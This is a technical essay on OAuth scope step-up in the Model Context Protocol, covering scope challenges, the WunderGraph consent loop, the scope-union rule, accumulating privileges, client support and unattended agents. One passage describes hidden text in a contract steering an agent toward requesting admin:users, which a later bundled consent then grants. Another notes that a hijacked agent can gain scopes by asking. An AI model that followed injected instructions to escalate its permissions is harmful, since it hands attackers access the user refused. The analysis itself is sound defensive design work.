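In the running example, an agent has summarised a contract with a `files:read` token. The user now asks it to save the summary in the same folder. Under Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, this happens:

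1. The client calls the file-saving tool with its current token.
2. The server finds that the token is valid but lacks `files:write`. It refuses the call and names the missing scope.
3. The client adds `files:write` to the scopes it already had and opens the user's browser at the authorisation server.
4. The user approves, and the authorisation server issues a new token with both scopes.
5. The client repeats the call with the new token.

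The refusal in step 2 is called a scope challenge. It has the status code 403 and a `WWW-Authenticate` header containing the error `insufficient_scope`, the missing scope (`files:write`) and the address of the server's metadata document.

If the repeated call also fails, the rules say the client may try "no more than a few times" before it treats the refusal as permanent. The official Ruby development kit allows one retry (koic, 2026, *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)*). The kit also ignores any refresh token at this point, because a refresh would return a token with the same scopes and the call would fail again.

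Some tools need two scopes. If a tool reads a file and emails it, the server should name both `files:read` and `mail:send` in one challenge, so the user only has to authorise the action in the browser once.

The server should also check scopes before the tool runs. Otherwise, a tool might save a report and then fail to email it because the `mail:send` scope is missing. After the user approves, the client repeats the whole call and the tool saves a second copy. A proposed addition to the TypeScript kit avoids this by letting developers declare the scopes for each tool, which the kit checks before the tool runs (SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*).

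Step-up works only if the agent can see tools that it can't yet use. If the file server listed only the three tools that `files:read` allows, the model would never call the file-saving tool and the server would never send a challenge. Perhaps for this reason, GitHub's MCP server treats users differently depending on how they authenticate (GitHub, 2026). A classic personal access token has fixed scopes, so the server hides tools that the token doesn't cover. OAuth users get a scope challenge when they need another scope.

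### How much a server should ask for

A server could use a challenge to request more than the current call needs and save the user a prompt later. A draft of the MCP rules from mid-July 2026 described three strategies. Suppose an agent with `files:read` tries to create a calendar event:

| Strategy in the draft | What the challenge includes | Example | Tools after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Only the scopes for this operation | `calendar:write` | 4 |
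| Recommended | Also related scopes that are often used together | `calendar:write calendar:read` | 6 |
| Extended | Also scopes the client may need soon | `calendar:write calendar:read mail:send` | 7 |

The strategy names came from the November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol, where they meant something else. That revision also had servers repeat scopes the client already held, and only the extended strategy added related scopes. The July draft moved related scopes into the recommended strategy. The final text, published two weeks later, dropped all three strategies.

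The wider strategies are hard to distinguish from bundling, which the security guidance calls a mistake when it combines unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts. However, the user can still see each scope separately, and perhaps refuse one, and the request comes with a specific task. These are advantages over an omnibus scope, but creating an event still doesn't require `mail:send`.

Related scopes are easier to justify. An agent usually has to look up free time before it creates a meeting, so `calendar:read` is part of the same task. The extended strategy depends on predicting which scopes the agent will need later, which the server can't do well because it receives only a tool call, not the user's plans. Suppose 30 of every 100 users who create an event go on to send mail. Adding `mail:send` to the challenge would save 30 prompts but give 70 agents a permission they never use.

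The final text leaves little room for either. It describes the scopes in a challenge as those required for the current request, and clients must treat them as authoritative for that request. A client that receives `mail:send` in a calendar challenge therefore can't tell that the scope is optional. But the text also refers to "whatever scope-inclusion strategy a server adopts", and naming only the necessary scopes is a SHOULD, so a server that asks for more doesn't violate a mandatory requirement.

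### The endless consent loop

WunderGraph makes Cosmo, an open-source GraphQL API platform whose MCP server offers selected API operations as tools. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes what happened in 2026 when the company gave each tool its own scopes and tested them with the example client from the official TypeScript SDK.

The client connected with `employees:read` and called `get_employees` successfully. It then called `update_employee_mood`, which needs `employees:write`. The browser kept opening for consent.

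The kit was replacing its old scopes with the ones in each challenge:

| Call | Token's scope | Scope in the challenge | New token's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| `update_employee_mood` | `employees:read` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` |
| `get_employees` | `employees:write` | `employees:read` | `employees:read` |
| `update_employee_mood` | `employees:read` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` |

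Each approval removed the permission the next call needed. A limit on retries wouldn't have helped much, because each retry could succeed before the next call failed. The client would have had to detect that it was repeatedly requesting the same scope for the same tool.

The rules were partly to blame for the kit's behaviour. The November 2025 revision relied on servers to repeat a client's existing scopes in the challenge, and didn't specify whether clients should merge or replace them. Cosmo's server named only the scope for the current operation, as the older OAuth standard RFC 6750 and MCP's security guidance advise. When a client replaced its existing scopes with the one named, this more careful approach caused the loop.

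Soormally argues that servers shouldn't have to repeat old scopes when they ask for new ones. The stronger argument for this is that if a challenge for a write operation also lists `employees:read`, nobody can tell from it what the operation requires. The argument that a server without stored sessions can't easily know the old scopes is weaker, because the server has just received the token and can usually read its scopes. Cosmo's workaround, a setting called `scope_challenge_include_token_scopes`, reads them this way.

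### What SEP-835 and SEP-2350 settled

The MCP project makes changes through numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-835, part of the November 2025 revision, established the basic exchange, in which the server sends a 403 reply with `insufficient_scope` and the client asks the user to grant more scopes. It also defined where a client finds the scopes for its first request.

SEP-2350, part of the July 2026 revision, made the client responsible for keeping its earlier permissions. If S is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and C the set in the new challenge, the client requests:

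S ∪ C

In the WunderGraph test, the first step-up would request `employees:read` and `employees:write` together, which would end the loop. Soormally had asked for this rule, for challenges that describe only the current operation, and for a clearer meaning of "authoritative", and the July text has all three.

The Agentic AI Foundation says the change was made because agents' tasks can run for a long time across several systems and need new privileges along the way. That is a good reason to keep a permission until the task is done, but a weaker reason to keep it afterwards.

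In Model Context Protocol's step-up procedure, the client combines the new scopes with those it previously *requested*, but an earlier passage in the same document refers to those the user previously *granted*. This inconsistency matters if the user refused any of the requested scopes.

Suppose hidden text in a contract leads the agent to call the tool that adds users. The client requests `admin:users`, and the user refuses. An hour later the user asks the agent to save a file. A client that adds new scopes to those it has already requested will now ask for `files:read`, `admin:users` and `files:write`. The user expects a prompt about files and may approve the whole list, which would grant the `admin:users` scope that the attack needs and the user had refused.

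A client can avoid this by remembering only the scopes the user granted, which the authorisation server must report whenever they differ from those requested. MCP Inspector, the project's testing tool, combines the new scopes with those its token holds (Model Context Protocol).

### How a narrow token becomes a broad one

A union never removes anything. An administrator who uses one agent for a varied day's work could end up here:

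| Time | Task | Scope added | Tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Summarise a contract | `files:read` | 3 |
| 10:00 | Save the summary | `files:write` | 5 |
| 11:00 | Look for a free hour | `calendar:read` | 7 |
| 12:00 | Create a meeting | `calendar:write` | 8 |
| 13:00 | Email the summary | `mail:send` | 9 |
| 16:00 | Add a new colleague | `admin:users` | 12 |

By 16:00 the token allows everything that `full-access` would have allowed at 09:00, and the user has gone through six consent requests instead of one.

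Step-up still reduced the exposure that day. By 17:00 the agent had accumulated 62 tool-hours of access, 35% less than the 96 it would have had with a token that covered all 12 tools from the start. The three account-management tools were available for one hour instead of eight.

The advantage shrinks if the client keeps its grant. From the second day on, both agents start with 12 tools. Over five such days, the totals are 446 and 480 tool-hours, a 7% difference. A thief who copies the client's refresh token on the second morning gets the same access in either case.

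Step-up works much better for an agent with a narrower job. If its user only summarises contracts and saves the results, the agent has access to only five tools for as long as it runs. Step-up therefore helps most when an agent never needs the dangerous scopes, and least when a general assistant eventually needs them all.

### Ways to shrink a token again

One remedy is to drop a scope after use, but the July 2026 revision has no rule for this. OAuth already lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it redeems a refresh token. The client could therefore securely store a refresh token that covers all six scopes and use it to get a `files:read` access token for the next contract. A leaked access token would then expose three tools, though a leaked refresh token would still expose 12.

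Users can sometimes narrow access by hand. A Cloudflare portal puts several MCP servers behind one address. Cloudflare's *Session management for MCP server portals* (2026) describes how a user can ask the agent for the server selection page, then switch servers off or change which data they may reach, without leaving the agent application. The feature is deployed, but it limits access by server and by data, and the user has to remember to use it.

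MCP already recommends short-lived access tokens, but these don't stop scopes from accumulating on their own, because a refresh normally returns every scope the user has approved. The underlying grant has to expire too. *Secure an OpenAI ChatGPT App*, a code example from Curity, which sells identity software, is designed so that an agent loses all access after a short time. The user then has to approve access again, so the operator reduces standing access but has to prompt users more often.

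A client could also hold a separate token for each task, such as one with `files:read` and another with `calendar:write`, and choose between them for each call. This would have prevented WunderGraph's loop without combining the scopes in one token. The specification seems to permit this, since it lets clients handle a scope error in "other, appropriate ways", but it doesn't describe the method, and no MCP client appears to use it yet. The client would need to know which token suits which tool, and under MCP's core rules it gets that information only when a call fails.

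### A granted scope doesn't show that anyone is watching

Granting a token its scopes one at a time doesn't ensure that the user is present when the agent later uses them. In an example from WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the call doesn't trigger a challenge. The server may need to confirm that the user is still there, but MCP provides no standard way to do so.

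OAuth addresses that question in RFC 9470, which lets a service demand a recent or stronger sign-in. The service replies with a 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`, and can set a maximum age for the sign-in. MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS warns that developers confuse this mechanism with the scope challenge because they call both "step-up". If a server used the scope challenge to check for a human, the client would respond by requesting broader access, which is the wrong result when nobody may be supervising it.

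Old sign-ins are a bigger problem with agents than with websites. An agent may stay connected for days or resume a paused job the next morning, and people use agents so that they can do something else while the agent works.

WorkOS suggests that the server send the user to a web page to approve the specific operation. The approval should be tied to the user, to a fresh sign-in and to a hash of the tool's arguments, so that an agent can't get approval to delete one file and use it to delete another. The approval should also expire quickly and work only once. WorkOS sells software for this, but the design adds limits that a scope lacks. The server can deliver the page through URL mode elicitation, although MCP doesn't allow this to replace its normal authorisation of the client.

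### Which clients support it

Support improved during 2026 but remained uneven:

| Client | Step-up support | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes, after several fixes | February to June 2026 |
| MCP Inspector | Yes, and it keeps existing scopes | 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Yes, but through its own signal | August 2026 |
| Cursor | Reported missing, with no fix listed | February to June 2026 |

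Claude Code added step-up in February. *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a list kept by the MCP software vendor MintMCP, describes two ways that refresh tokens interfered with it. Until a March release, step-up failed whenever the client had a refresh token. Until April, when a challenge named a scope that the client's token already had, the client could refresh the token silently instead of asking the user. The Claude Code documentation says that version 2.1.232 and later can also use the July 2026 revision with servers that support it.

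#### Cursor

In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that Cursor displayed the insufficient-scope error but gave the user no way to approve the missing scope, so the user had to log out completely and start again. The person who replied offered to pass this on but couldn't find a server to test it with, because all the servers they used granted the same permissions as the user's account. Client developers have little reason to build step-up while servers don't use it, and server developers have a reason to request every scope at the start if their users can't approve more later.

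The gap probably still existed in the middle of the year. A separate bug report about Cursor's cloud agents, from May or later, described it as a current problem. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Cursor* lists releases up to 30 June and includes no fix for step-up, although it also says that no MCP issues are open. Release notes can be incomplete, so this isn't conclusive.

Cursor has also had the opposite problem. *MCP OAuth always sends prompt=consent, forcing 'Approval required' loops in enterprise tenants*, a report from August, describes sign-in requests that always trigger a consent page. At companies that don't let employees give consent themselves, users were stopped at an "Approval required" page on every connection, even though an administrator had already approved the application. Any step-up that requires the user's own consent would fail there too.

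#### ChatGPT

*Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, noted that the company's Apps SDK documentation didn't match SEP-835. Under SEP-835, MCP servers should refuse the HTTP request with a 403, but OpenAI told developers to return an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with the challenge in a field called `mcp/www_authenticate`.

OpenAI's *Authentication*, which now covers plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, still says that ChatGPT shows its sign-in screen for a tool only if the server returns this field. A server that follows only the MCP rules may therefore correctly refuse a call without the user getting a chance to approve it. To support both kinds of client, the server has to recognise ChatGPT and answer it differently.

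OpenAI's documentation isn't consistent either. Another passage tells servers to answer an invalid token with a 401, which should make the client repeat the sign-in. A developer who did this reported in April that ChatGPT told the user in text to re-authenticate but never opened the sign-in page (*ChatGPT does not re-trigger OAuth on 401 + WWW-Authenticate for MCP tool calls*).

The advantage of OpenAI's approach is that each tool's description lists the scopes it needs, so the client can determine before a call that `create_doc` requires `docs.write`. It could then choose the right token for each task, or tell the user in advance what a job will involve.

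#### Other clients and development kits

Zuplo's *VS Code and GitHub Copilot* reports that VS Code was still using the November 2025 revision on 31 July 2026. That revision includes step-up but not the union rule. The Ruby development kit gained client support for step-up in June, while the server-side proposal for the TypeScript kit was still open in May.

### Agents with no user present

Step-up relies on somebody to answer the prompt. An agent that obtains its token in its own name, through OAuth's client credentials grant, has no user to ask. When such an agent receives a scope challenge, MCP lets it attempt the step-up or abort the request immediately.

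Aborting is usually the better choice. If the authorisation server's policy allows the wider scope, the server can issue it without a person approving it, so a hijacked agent can get the scope by asking. The narrow starting token then protects against little more than someone stealing the token without the agent's credentials. If the policy doesn't allow the scope, asking again achieves nothing. Aborting at least leaves an error that the operator can investigate.

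An agent may also be working for a user who is away. MCP recommends that clients acting for a user attempt the step-up, with no exception for when the user is absent, so the client has to decide how long to wait. When MCP Inspector's command-line version has no terminal through which to reach a person, it stops immediately with the error `auth_required` instead of waiting up to 15 minutes for a sign-in. It also has an option to use only stored tokens and never start a sign-in or step-up.

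Under enterprise-managed authorisation, where a company's identity provider approves access, the Inspector gets the wider token without prompting the user. This lets unattended work continue, but leaves the administrator's policy as the only protection.

Stopping can leave a job with several steps unfinished. Suppose a nightly agent is meant to read new contracts, save a report and email it to the legal department, but has no `mail:send` scope. It will read the contracts and save the report, then fail to send the email. The rule about naming all the required scopes at once doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a single operation and the email is a separate call.

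The operator therefore has to choose the scopes before the job runs. A supervised trial run to find out which ones the job needs is better than granting all six to be safe. If the agent starts with `files:read`, the server will challenge it for `files:write` and then `mail:send`. The operator can give the nightly job those three scopes, which cover six tools instead of 12, and have it abort on any other challenge. A later request for `admin:users` would stop the job, and the operator would see it in the log the next morning.
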